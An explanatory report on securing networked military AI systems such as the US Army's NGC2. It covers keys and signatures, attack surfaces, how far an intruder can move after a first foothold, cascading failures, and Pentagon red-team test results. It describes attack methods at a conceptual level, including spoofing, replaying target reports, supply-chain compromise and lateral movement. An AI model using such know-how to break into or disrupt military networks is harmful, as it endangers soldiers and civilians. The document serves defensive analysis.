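# Cybersecurity and Cryptography for Networked Military AI

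## What is a networked military AI system, and what must be protected?

A networked military AI system is a group of machines that collect information, process it with AI models and pass the results to commanders and weapons over shared communications links. The group may include drones, ground sensors, radios, soldiers' tablets, servers in vehicles, satellite terminals and headquarters screens. Engineers call the system distributed because no single machine, or node, does the whole job. For example, one node carries the camera, another runs the model that identifies a tank in the picture, and another shows the result to the officer who decides how to respond. The nodes can act together only by exchanging data. Near the front, most of that data goes by radio, and the enemy tries to read, block or fake it.

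Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data. Cryptography is a narrower, mathematical field that uses secret values called keys to transform data so that outsiders cannot read it or forge it undetected.

Armies passed target data between staff cells long before AI. Breaking Defense (2025) describes the process in a US division. One cell manages the airspace and chooses the means of attack, another picks the artillery unit with the best position and the most rounds, and the target data then goes to the cell that directs the guns. By then the target may have moved. AI-supported networks are meant to speed up this process, but they probably also remove some of the pauses in which a person might have noticed that a report looked wrong. This makes it more important that the messages are genuine.

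### NGC2 and its four layers

The US Army is trying to build such a network, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). According to the Army press release *Army leaders* (2026), it replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace management with one body of data that every function shares. The Army wants faster decisions, and communications that keep working when a force spreads out to survive. *Army Modernization* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes four layers of NGC2.

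| Layer | What it provides | Funding request, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The tools that commanders and soldiers use, including a shared picture of the battlefield | $215 million |
| Data | One common source of information for the applications, with AI and analysis services | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Servers, storage and cloud computing, plus the means to work without the cloud | $1,211 million |
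| Transport | Radios, satellite links and other equipment that moves data between users | $1,742 million |

Infrastructure and transport account for nearly nine-tenths of the money. The data layer is the cheapest of the four, but the Army calls it the heart of the system because every application uses it. A false entry there can appear on many screens at once.

A fire mission shows what passes between the layers. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes a May 2026 exercise in Colorado. Every forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for the artillery, carried a device on a mesh network, in which radios relay one another's traffic. The observer's entry crossed the mesh to the division's main system (transport). Algorithms there sorted it by type and published it (data) to the artillery's shared picture and fire-control program (application). An officer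 then sent the mission to the guns. Servers in command vehicles, which the Army calls hubs, supplied the computing (infrastructure), and combat vehicles connected to the hubs as "spokes".

AI is used near the start of this chain. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) describes an earlier exercise in which a drone streamed live video for automated object detection. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters in U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) that soldiers had spent a week training the models to label old vehicle hulks on the range as tanks, and that each label then generated a fire mission. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, adds that the software only nominates targets and the commander decides whether to fire. This is a real safeguard,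 but the commander relies on what the network delivers to make that decision.

The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" in July 2026. A month later, GAO reported a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but found neither a year-by-year schedule of units nor an estimate of the programme's total lifetime cost. One division's full set costs more than $1 billion. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported that the first corps to hand in its old network was getting only the transport and infrastructure layers at first, while I Corps, which faces the Pacific, would get all four layers. The Army hopes to finish equipping I Corps by the end of fiscal 2027, though the corps commander said the pace depended on resources, according to Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander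 says*. Old and new equipment will therefore have to work together for some years.

### A network of 24 nodes

A division has too many machines to follow one by one, so this example uses a small invented network of 24 nodes: 20 reconnaissance drones, two ground stations, one field server that runs AI models and one command system. The ground stations relay traffic between the drones and the server. The server searches the drones' video for vehicles, and the command system shows the results to an officer. The server is an edge device, meaning a node that computes in the field instead of in a distant data centre. Any drone that runs its own model on board is also an edge device.

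Six kinds of traffic cross this network:

- Video goes from the drones through a ground station to the server, and takes up most of the radio capacity.
- Position reports give each drone's location, speed and remaining battery.
- Target reports go from the server to the command system. Each one holds a type of object, its coordinates, a time and a score for how confident the model is.
- Orders go the other way: search this valley, follow that truck, come home.
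- Model updates carry new versions of the AI software out to the drones, and field images come back for training. Unmanned Systems Technology's *DIU contract advances rapid edge AI retraining for counter drone systems* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which units send data to analysts and wait weeks for a better model, and a Pentagon contract to show retraining on the device itself within hours.
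- Keys, the secret values that protect everything else, have to reach each node before it can use the network, and the unit has to replace them from time to time.

Real formations send more data than this. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) describes vehicle sensors that report fuel and ammunition levels, and sensors on soldiers that report vital signs so medics and commanders can follow casualties as they happen.

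### Why the links matter so much

Inside a single computer, the camera, processor and screen exchange data over short wires in a closed case, and an attacker generally has to get hold of the case to interfere. If the same parts are on opposite sides of a valley, they exchange all their data by radio. A cut link then stops the work just as a broken component would, and a false message does the same damage as a faulty component.

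Suppose each link in a network works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others. For a drone's video to reach an officer as a target report, three links in a row must work: drone to ground station, ground station to server, and server to command system. The chance that all three work is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If every drone can use either of two ground stations, there are two routes to the server. Each route works about 90% of the time, and both fail together only about 1% of the time, so the chance that the report gets through rises to about 94%. This calculation assumes that links fail independently, but jamming can make them fail together. Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that nobody can receive it, and one jammer near both ground stations can block both routes at once.

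The harm from a lost link depends on where the computing is done. Defense One describes a test in which simulated jamming cut a cavalry squadron off from its division's cloud. The soldiers kept tracking the battle on their own equipment, and their data merged with the division's again once they had removed the jammer. The test was planned and had a known end, but it shows that a network need not collapse when its centre is unreachable.

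The Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies' *Cognitive Autonomy* briefing slides propose going further by running algorithms at the edge, so that less raw data has to travel, and using federated learning, in which models train where the data is and share only what they have learned. Limited computing power in the field constrains this approach. Heininger quotes an Army project manager who says that computing is almost unconstrained at the strategic level but "an entirely different story" in a foxhole. Moving the models forward also changes what is exposed, since drones transmit less video but more model updates, and they carry valuable software that the enemy may recover.

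### Five properties to protect

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for writers of internet standards, treats security as several fairly independent properties, so a system can have one and lack another. Five properties matter for the 24-node network.

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data. If the enemy could read the position reports, it could track the drones back to the field where they land and shell the crew. Vital signs would also be useful to the enemy, because they show how many soldiers can still fight at any moment.

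Integrity means that nobody can alter data without the receiver finding out. A forger leaves marks on paper but not in a digital message, where, as Rescorla and Korver point out, all bits look alike. Changing one digit in a target's coordinates can move the aim point by a kilometre, from an enemy battery to a village.

A message can also arrive intact but come from the wrong sender. Authenticity is the assurance that a message comes from the node named as its sender. Without authenticity, an enemy could pose as the command system and order all 20 drones to land. Sending false signals or messages that pass as genuine is called spoofing.

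Freshness is easier to overlook. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines fresh data as recently generated and "not replayed from some earlier interaction". An enemy could record a genuine target report about a column at a bridge and transmit it again two hours later, when friendly troops hold the bridge. The report came from the server and is unaltered, but it is out of date. The enemy could do this without decrypting the report.

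Availability means that the system works when its users need it. If jamming cuts off the video for the ten minutes it takes a column to cross the bridge, the users do not see the column. Cryptography helps little here, because a key cannot get a signal through noise. Connectivity problems can have the same effect as an attack. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that such problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of NGC2 during the Army's desert exercise in California.

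These properties can conflict. Axios also describes an early version of the tablet software that made troops type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. The requirement protected authenticity but made the software less available to the soldiers. Commanders pressed the vendors for a redesign with a single login and further checks in the background.

### Keys, encryption and signatures

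Encryption combines an algorithm, which is a mathematical procedure, with a key. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that security should depend on keeping the key secret, never the algorithm. This matters to an army because the enemy will eventually capture a radio and work out how it operates, and the capture should compromise only the keys inside it.

In symmetric encryption, the sender scrambles a message with a key and the receiver restores it with the same key. It is fast enough for video, but it is hard to get the key to both ends without anyone else obtaining it. That may take a courier or a fill device, which loads keys into radios and other machines. Giving all 24 nodes the same key would be simpler, but anyone who captured one drone could then read all the nodes' traffic.

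Public-key encryption eases the problem of delivering keys. Each node has a public key, which it can give to anyone, and a linked private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Two machines that have never shared a secret can therefore set one up over a channel the enemy is listening to. Public-key calculations are slow, so designers mostly use them to establish a symmetric key, then encrypt the data itself with that key.

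A key pair can also be used to sign orders. The command system computes a value, called a digital signature, from the order and its own private key, and attaches it to the order. A drone checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the order or signed it with another key. All 20 drones can carry that public key, and an enemy who takes one apart still cannot use the key to forge an order. But with a shared symmetric key, any node that can check a message can also forge one. The drones also need to know that the public key belongs to the command system, so they rely on a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted party that ties a key to a named machine.

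A signature does not hide the order, and it does not show that the order is new rather than a replay unless the signed part includes something like a time or a counter. It also does not show that the contents are true. If the model has labelled a tractor as a tank, the server will sign that label and the signature will still be valid.

### Where an attacker can stand

NIST defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. On one of the 20 drones, these points include the radio, the satellite-navigation receiver, the maintenance port and the route by which new software arrives. The camera is another, because the model processes whatever somebody places in front of the lens. An enemy's position determines which of these points it can reach.

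The easiest position for an attacker to take is that of a listener. Radio signals go out in all directions, and anyone within range can record them. Encryption hides the contents but not the fact that something is transmitting. Lawrence notes that in Ukraine even very small signals have led to attacks on units within minutes, including by drones.

An enemy who also transmits can insert false messages, replay old ones, interfere with messages in transit, or jam the signal. Signatures and freshness checks let the receiver reject false or replayed messages, but they don't prevent jamming.

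Internet designers usually assume that an attacker controls nearly the whole channel but that the machines at each end are sound, according to Rescorla and Korver, who call protection "extraordinarily difficult" once an end machine is compromised. An army cannot count on sound machines, because drones crash and crews abandon vehicles. Whoever holds a captured drone may hold its keys, software and AI model, and can pose as a genuine node until the rest of the network stops accepting those keys. In ASDNews' *Redwire Supports US Army Modernization* (2026), a vendor describes a reconnaissance drone that also routed other users' data during an NGC2 exercise. Capturing such a drone would put the enemy in the path of other users' messages.

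An attacker in the supply chain does not need to go near the front. Axios counts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in NGC2, and *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports a further $93.6 million in awards for applications. Malicious code planted at one of these firms would arrive as a normal update with a valid signature. Army officials told Axios that they scan and review each application before it enters the system and keep scanning it while it is in use. In one test, monitoring tools automatically isolated an application that was behaving oddly while investigators worked out whether someone had tampered with it.

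That leaves the authorised insider, whom Shirey defines as a user working from inside the system's security perimeter. An insider has a real account and real keys, so every cryptographic check succeeds. The remaining defences are limits on what each account may see and do, and records of how it was used. An internal Army memo of 2025 faulted an early NGC2 prototype on both. Both are also central to zero trust, a design in which the network checks every request wherever it comes from. Even a strict zero-trust network would accept a false target report from an officer whose job is to send target reports.

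## Does connecting more machines make the whole easier to attack?

An extra connection can raise the chance that an attacker gets in while lowering the damage that follows, or the reverse. Downer and Rosario (2026), who are US Army communications engineers, don't separate these two risks in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to ensure secure Army communications*. They write that the attack surface grows as Army networks expand and carry more data, treat this as obvious, and go straight on to remedies.

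### Measuring an attack surface

Two computer scientists, Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, turned the attack surface into something an engineer can measure. Many attacks work by sending data into a system or getting data out of it, so they list everything an attacker could use for either purpose:

- Entry and exit points are the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send it out. Some do so indirectly. If one function takes in a password and hands it to another for checking, both are entry points.
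- Channels are the connections through which an outsider reaches that code, such as a drone's radio link.
- Untrusted data items are stored items, such as configuration files, that the system shares with outsiders. An attacker who alters such a file today can affect the program that reads it tomorrow.

They then prove a theorem that supports the Army's claim. If two similar systems operate in the same surroundings, and one has every entry point, channel and data item of the other plus at least one more, it is open to every potential attack on the other and at least one besides. The proof is short because a "potential attack" here means any sequence of events in which data crosses the system's boundary, including a soldier's ordinary login. A new connection therefore adds potential attacks, but the theorem doesn't show how many of them would be useful to an attacker.

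Manadhata and Wing estimate that by dividing the damage an attacker could do with each item by the effort of gaining access to it. They judge the damage from a piece of code by its privileges, since an attacker who takes over a program can do whatever that program may do. They judge effort by the access rights the attacker would need first. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, add up these ratios to get separate totals for code, channels and data. They call a plain count misleading because it treats a program that controls the whole machine as equal to one that controls very little.

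A count of links has the same fault. The number of possible pairs grows far faster than the number of machines, from 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 among 24 nodes to 124,750 among 500. But most pairs never communicate directly. The 24-node network described earlier has only 43 links, two from each drone to the ground stations and three that join the stations, the server and the command system.

Even those 43 differ greatly in importance. Suppose an engineer gives each of the 40 drone links a damage score of 1 and an effort score of 4. Together they contribute 40 × 1/4 = 10. The route for new software gets a damage score of 20, because it leads to every drone, and an effort score of 1, because nobody checks the software's signatures. That route contributes 20, twice as much as all the drone links together. If the unit starts checking signatures and the effort score rises to 10, the route's contribution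 falls to 2, even though the unit has removed no links. These scores are invented, but real ones also rest partly on judgement.

There is some evidence that systems with larger attack surfaces are easier to attack. Manadhata and Wing report that Howard, Pincus and Wing scored seven versions of Windows on 20 features that attackers often used. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface, which was consistent with the versions' relative susceptibility to worms such as Code Red and Nimda. But the researchers chose the features and weights using their own knowledge of Windows, so agreement with what experts already believed is fairly weak support.

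Manadhata and Wing use the metric only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one product, and they leave out the attacker's skill. An engineer's list of items is probably also incomplete, because *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021) adds 254 components that earlier work had missed. A smaller surface can also be less safe. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which removes some ways in but also a defence. Similarly, a monitoring device on a military network adds a node to attack but may help detect intruders.

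### The chance that one node falls

Suppose that each node has a 1% chance of being compromised over some period, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* nodes stay uncompromised is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 21% for 24 nodes, 50% for 69, and more than 99% for 500. An army with many hundreds of devices should therefore assume that the enemy controls at least one of them.

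The formula does not account for connections, so five hundred computers that never exchanged a message would give the same 99%. Connecting them matters because it may raise the 1%, since an attacker can try each node from a distance, and because it gives the attacker a way to reach other nodes after compromising the first.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can try every node. An attacker with time for only ten attempts has about a 10% chance of success, whether the network has 24 nodes or 500. This limit applies to an attacker who has to capture drones by hand, but not to one who has automated tools and a way to contact every node.

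Nodes that share software are not compromised independently. Suppose all 500 nodes run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that the enemy knows a flaw that opens any machine running it. The chance that at least one node falls drops from 99% to 1%, but if one falls, all of them can. The average number of compromised nodes is five in both cases, but with independent flaws the enemy nearly always holds a handful of nodes and practically never all 500. An army can plan for the loss of five drones, so the shared flaw is probably more dangerous.

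*The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) describes a civilian failure that involved no attacker. A fault in one security company's software hit more than 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2011) had tried to explain why dependence on Windows had not already caused something worse. He credited the variety in everything around the operating system. Users had different firewalls, antivirus programs and servers, so a worm that got through in one place failed in another. An army that issues one standard set of equipment to every division gives up some of this accidental protection.

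### What one foothold can reach

Security engineers call the first machine an intruder controls a foothold. In a flat network of 500 nodes, every node can contact every other, so one foothold exposes them all. If the designers divide the network into ten closed zones of 50 nodes, a foothold exposes only the nodes in its own zone.

The enemy may have a foothold in several zones at once, so the gain is less than tenfold. With a 1% chance of compromise per node, each zone has about a 39% chance of holding at least one compromised machine. On average the enemy can then reach 197 nodes, compared with 497 on the flat network. The gain is larger in the worst case, since the enemy has a foothold in all ten zones only about once in 11,000 cases. However, no useful military network can have fully closed zones, because a target report has to get from the drone to the headquarters. How far an intruder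 gets depends largely on these connections between zones.

Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with an intruder achieving a goal. Each point on the graph is a situation, such as "the intruder controls a ground station", and each arrow is a step that leads to another situation. Red teams, the authorised testers who act as the attacker, used to draw these graphs by hand. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* puts the practical limit of hand drawing at about a hundred nodes. The automated method uses model checking, a technique for finding errors in designs. An engineer writes a rule, such as "no intruder ever controls the command system", and a program looks for sequences of steps that break it.

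Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a tool called NetSPA that draws attack graphs from a network's firewall rules and known vulnerabilities. Network size is no longer much of an obstacle to this analysis. In *Modeling Modern Network Attacks and Countermeasures Using Attack Graphs*, Ingols et al. (2009) analysed a simulated network of more than 40,000 machines in under two minutes. Ingols told MIT News that the order in which an attacker can reach machines matters because patching takes a long time. A defender who first patches machines the attacker cannot yet reach leaves the exposed ones open in the meantime.

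In the 24-node network, adding one link can make an attack much more likely to succeed. An enemy who holds a drone and wants the command system must take over a ground station, then the server, then the command system. If each step succeeds 10% of the time and the enemy can try both ground stations, the overall chance is about 0.2%. If somebody connects that drone directly to the command system so that the officer can watch the raw video, the chance rises to about 10%. Adding that one link to the existing 43 increases the risk about fiftyfold, whereas a new link between two drones would barely change it.

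Malware that copies itself spreads through a network much as a disease spreads through a population. To estimate whether an outbreak will grow, multiply the number of machines that an infected one can contact by the chance of infecting each of them before somebody cleans the first. If the result is above one, each infection leads to more than one new infection and the outbreak grows. If it is below one, the outbreak usually dies out. Take a 3% chance per contact:

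| Network | Machines within contact | New infections per infected machine |
|---|---|---|
| 24 nodes, flat | 23 | 0.7 |
| 500 nodes, flat | 499 | 15 |
| 500 nodes, in closed zones of 50 | 49 | 1.5 |

In the network with zones, the malware would spread within its zone and stop at the edge. If defenders cleaned machines twice as fast, the chance of infection per contact would roughly halve, and the outbreak would probably fade even inside the zone. On the flat network of 500 machines, with the same improvement, each infection would still cause more than seven new ones.

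### More routes and more copies

More connections can improve availability, as the drones' second route to the server showed, although they have added risk in most of the examples so far. A message needs only one working path, and three independent paths that each fail 20% of the time all fail together only 0.8% of the time. Confidentiality gets worse as more machines hold a copy of a secret, because a leak from any one of them exposes it. If three machines each hold a copy, and each copy independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

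The cryptographer Adi Shamir described this conflict in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). A key kept in a single well-guarded place is secure, but one accident can destroy it. Extra copies guard against accidents but give spies more chances to steal it. Shamir proposed dividing the key into pieces so that any *k* of them rebuild it and *k* − 1 of them reveal nothing.

For *k* = 2, the key is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any value. Shamir uses whole numbers and remainders after division by a prime number, so seeing one point leaves every possible key exactly as likely as it was before.

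Suppose that each storage place leaks what it holds 5% of the time and loses it 20% of the time, again independently.

| How a unit stores a key | Enemy learns the key | Unit loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 20% |
| Three full copies | 14% | 0.8% |
| Three pieces, any two of which rebuild it | 0.7% | 10% |

The pieces do better than a single copy on both counts, but they are much less reliable than three full copies. The method suits a master key that a unit needs only occasionally. It does not help with live video, because the server needs the whole picture to find a vehicle in it.

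How adding sources affects integrity depends on the rule for accepting data. Suppose three sources send target reports and the enemy controls each with probability 5%. If the command system accepts a report from any one of them, the enemy can plant a false target 14% of the time. If two sources have to agree, that falls to 0.7%, but the system also discards true reports of targets that only one source saw.

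### When networks depend on each other

A network can also collapse because its parts depend on one another, even if the attacker never gets beyond the first machines hit. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) introduced the standard model of this. The model has two networks, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. Each power station needs one particular computer for control, and that computer needs the station for electricity. Some nodes fail at random and their partners fail with them, which breaks both networks into clusters. In the model, any node outside the main cluster also fails, and so does its partner. This breaks off more nodes, and the process repeats until no more fail.

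The mathematics is compact when links are random. Let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes that survive the first blow, and *P* the share still working at the end. The chance that a node has no link to the working cluster is e^(−kP). In a single network, a node works if it survives the blow and has at least one such link:

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−kP))

In a pair of interdependent networks, both the node and its partner need such a link, so the condition applies twice:

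*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−kP))²

The square makes the pair much more fragile. With an average of four links per node (*k* = 4), a single network that loses 40% of its nodes still has 53% working. A pair that loses 35% has 46% working, but a pair that loses 40% has nothing left. A single network shrinks gradually until 75% of its nodes are gone and it disappears, while the pair collapses suddenly at about 39%, when the surviving share *p* falls below 2.4554/*k*. Well-connected hubs also help less in a pair. They hold a single network together when nodes fail at random, but a hub in a pair may depend on a partner with only one or two links.

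Several assumptions make the model harsher than a real military network. Each node depends entirely on one partner, with no battery or spare. Small clusters count as dead, although the cavalry squadron kept working after jamming cut it off from its division's cloud. The results are exact only for infinitely large networks, and a network of 24 nodes would not show such a sharp threshold. But the model may be too mild in assuming that the first failures are random, because an enemy would choose which nodes to attack.

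Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested the result on a more realistic system in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. Using data on the 2,383-node Polish power grid, they simulated how electricity reroutes after a failure and overloads other lines. They then coupled the grid to a communications network, knocked out 5% of the nodes at random and varied the amount of coupling. In the simple model, coupling always did harm. In two of their three realistic versions, more coupling made the grid stronger, because operators could measure an overload and reduce the load before the overload spread. This held even when a local power cut could disable local communications. In the third version, the power equipment at a site failed as soon as the site's communications failed, and coupling again did harm.

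For a military network, this result is more useful than the threshold itself. If a drone can finish its task when the server stops responding, it gains from the connection and loses little without it. Otherwise, the connection adds another way for the drone to fail. An intermediate amount of connection may also be best. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that a few links between two networks let each absorb the other's overloads, but too many let large overloads pass back and forth. In Korkali and colleagues' models, however, either no coupling or full coupling was best, so the answer seems to depend on the physics of the particular system.

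### Perrow's argument

Perrow developed his more general case against complex systems from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a "normal accident" as one in which everybody tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected, and the effects cascade. Complexity produces the unexpected interaction, and tight coupling, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects the others, leaves no time to stop the cascade.

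For example, suppose a network speeds up fire missions, and a clock error at a ground station makes old position reports look current. The error hardly matters while reports arrive within a second. Then a radio fault delays them by several minutes, and the command system shows friendly vehicles where they no longer are. Somebody may notice if an officer has an hour to decide on a strike, but probably not if the network has cut that to a minute. An enemy can make this worse by searching for such combinations of faults and triggering them deliberately.

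Perrow's 2011 article applies the argument to cyberattack. Companies had linked reliable industrial control systems to ordinary office software, whose weaknesses then put the control systems at risk. Few people could see the danger, as one expert estimated that only about 100 people in the United States understood both kinds of system. An army that merges artillery, logistics and airspace software also needs people with the rare ability to understand all the systems being combined.

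Adding safeguards does not always make a system safer, because safeguards also add complexity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, causing the core to partly melt. But they reject Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are inevitable, arguing that he wrongly treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also remove unnecessary complexity, monitor the system and loosen the coupling between its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

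Perrow would not have objected to much of this, because he had long favoured modular systems, in which a failure stays inside one part. The disagreement is over how much safer a design can make a system without defeating its purpose. This is a difficult problem for military systems. Dulac and colleagues point out that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert flights when conditions are bad, but in war it has to be fast as well as safe. NGC2 is meant to save time, but loose coupling depends on having time to spare.

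### What connection gives the defender

The oldest reply to these worries is redundancy. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, a RAND Corporation study, considered how to keep communications going after an attack destroyed many sites at once. Adding spare elements one by one can bring an exponential gain in reliability, but only if their failures are roughly independent, which is a demanding condition. The three paths all fail at once 0.8% of the time, but a 5% chance that one jammer blocks all of them raises that figure to 5.8%. A fourth path of the same kind lowers it only to 5.2%, so the money would be better spent on a path that the jammer cannot block.

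Connection also improves monitoring. Downer and Rosario describe a planned operations centre that would pool records about cryptographic keys from across the Army and use AI to identify units likely to have problems. Commanders at all levels can now see data that only one directorate used to hold. Downer and Rosario report no measured benefit yet, and an intruder could use the same records to find units that manage their keys poorly. Still, defenders who see only one part of a network may miss an intruder who moves through several.

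Connecting machines also makes repair faster. The 25th Infantry Division has begun to use software that distributes keys as data over worldwide networks, according to Downer and Rosario. A unit that can do this can replace the keys a captured drone was carrying without waiting for a courier. Software repairs can travel the same way. But any route that reaches every machine quickly is also the most valuable one to an attacker, and the CrowdStrike outage showed how far a single fault in widely installed software can spread even without an attacker.

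### When the claim holds

Under Manadhata and Wing's theorem, adding any 25th node to the example network would enlarge the attack surface, but the added risk depends on what that node can control. It could be a wind sensor that sends readings to a ground station, has its own key and accepts no commands. An enemy who captures the sensor can send false wind readings and do little else. It could also be a contractor's laptop that can load software onto all 20 drones over the internet. An attacker who takes over the laptop controls the whole fleet.

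The claim that connecting more machines makes the whole easier to attack is therefore strongest when a new connection gives an outsider easy access to something valuable, or when an attacker can use one compromised node to reach many others. It is also stronger when the machines share software, because a single flaw can then expose all of them, or when every node holds the same secret. The claim is weakest for availability, because an extra route that fails for different reasons from the others makes a network harder to disable, provided that the nodes can still do something useful when every route is down.

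## What have security tests of military networks found?

Testers who attack real military networks have usually got in, although the best-defended networks now sometimes stop them. GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. The testers often needed only simple tools to take control, and operators mostly failed to notice. Combat testing also exposed vulnerabilities in WIN-T, a $12 billion mobile network that the Army used in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army's $12bn mobile internet network contains cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

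Much of the later public evidence comes from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. Since fiscal 2003 it has also run the Cyber Assessment Program, ordered by Congress, to test whether military commands can carry out their missions while their networks are under attack.

### Red teams on working networks

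Most of these assessments take place during large exercises. A red team may start beforehand, looking for a way into the command's network as a foreign intelligence service would, and pass any access it gains to the team playing the enemy. Exercise staff then work out how the intrusion would affect the mission, and assessors record how the defenders respond. An exercise lasts only a week or two, which gives a stealthy attacker little time, so some red teams stay on the networks for much longer. This lets them gain higher privileges and practise lateral movement, which means moving from the first machine they entered to others on the network.

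DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2022 covers 49 assessments. Red teams routinely broke through the outer defences. But at at least two commands, staff had hardened the headquarters networks so well that the red teams could not penetrate them or move around inside them, even when they started with some access. DOT&E considered trained defenders the most important factor in whether a network survived an attack.

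A year later, perimeter defences had improved at several commands. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes assessments at four armed services and nine combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport. Most had effective perimeter defences but often lacked good ones inside, and red teams that got in generally succeeded. This fits the earlier calculations about footholds, in which the damage depended mainly on how far an intruder could move after compromising the first machine.

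The fiscal 2022 assessments also found that lower-level organisations relied entirely on defences that higher-level ones ran for them. Some of those defences failed without the dependent organisations knowing. A count of vulnerable machines would not reveal this problem. DOT&E said the complexity of the arrangement made it hard to protect critical missions. Perrow would probably have expected this, since few people understood how the parts depended on one another.

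In both years, fairly simple cyberattacks by radio seriously disrupted missions. In such an attack, the enemy transmits a signal carrying harmful data, and the receiving system malfunctions when it processes that data. Unlike jamming, this gives the attacker a way into the machine behind the radio receiver, and it requires no internet connection. DOT&E complained that Pentagon cyber defence concentrated on internet-style networks and neglected both radio attacks and direct attacks on the internal wiring that links the control systems of aircraft, ships and vehicles.

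This result may be the most worrying in the record for a network of drones and radios, because every node has a receiver. It is also one of the hardest to evaluate, because DOT&E did not publish which systems failed, how many attacks it tried or how long the disruption lasted. DOT&E reported that it had gathered two years of data on transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft as friendly, and had built tools to reproduce the effects safely on aircraft flying in exercises.

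### The results for fiscal 2025

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest figures for individual weapons. The office assessed the survivability of 12 systems in the year to September 2025. Six were survivable. Four were not and two were only partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems were survivable.

Twelve systems are too few to establish that the rise from 30% to 50% reflects progress. If each system still had a 30% chance of passing, six or more out of 12 would pass by luck about one year in eight. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and "survivability" covers missiles and gunfire as well as cyberattack. The figures do suggest that a new US weapon reaching this stage of testing still has a substantial chance of failing.

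The Cyber Assessment Program supported more than 70 events in the same year.

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Special capabilities and projects, including AI | 17 |
| Effects of cyberattack on missions during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative network assessments and tabletop exercises | 12 |
| Non-kinetic capabilities, such as cyber and electronic attack | 12 |
| Physical security | 9 |
| Long-running red-team campaigns | 6 |

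Some of these events examined American attack capabilities, so the total overstates how often testers challenged a network's defences.

The program's main conclusion, as DOT&E reported it, was that dependencies between systems and between networks "magnify risks from local vulnerabilities". Shared cloud services had made data easier to exchange but had also concentrated the risks of several missions on the same infrastructure. In the long-running campaigns, red teams used access they had gained at commands around the world to prepare attacks in other regions.

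Red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Stronger defences probably explain part of this, but the red teams also lacked resources. DOT&E had reported in fiscal 2023 that the teams had lost many of their experienced operators over several years and would need many more years to recover. The test results alone can't separate the effect of stronger defences from that of weaker red teams.

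Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red-team attacks than they had before, which DOT&E counted as an improvement. The rise presumably meant that more crews were noticing and reporting attacks, not that there were more attacks. DOT&E credited a defence team that worked with the ships and sent out response plans beforehand. In other events, red teams and defenders worked together, so system owners could repair weaknesses almost as soon as the testers found them.

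### Buildings, data links and AI

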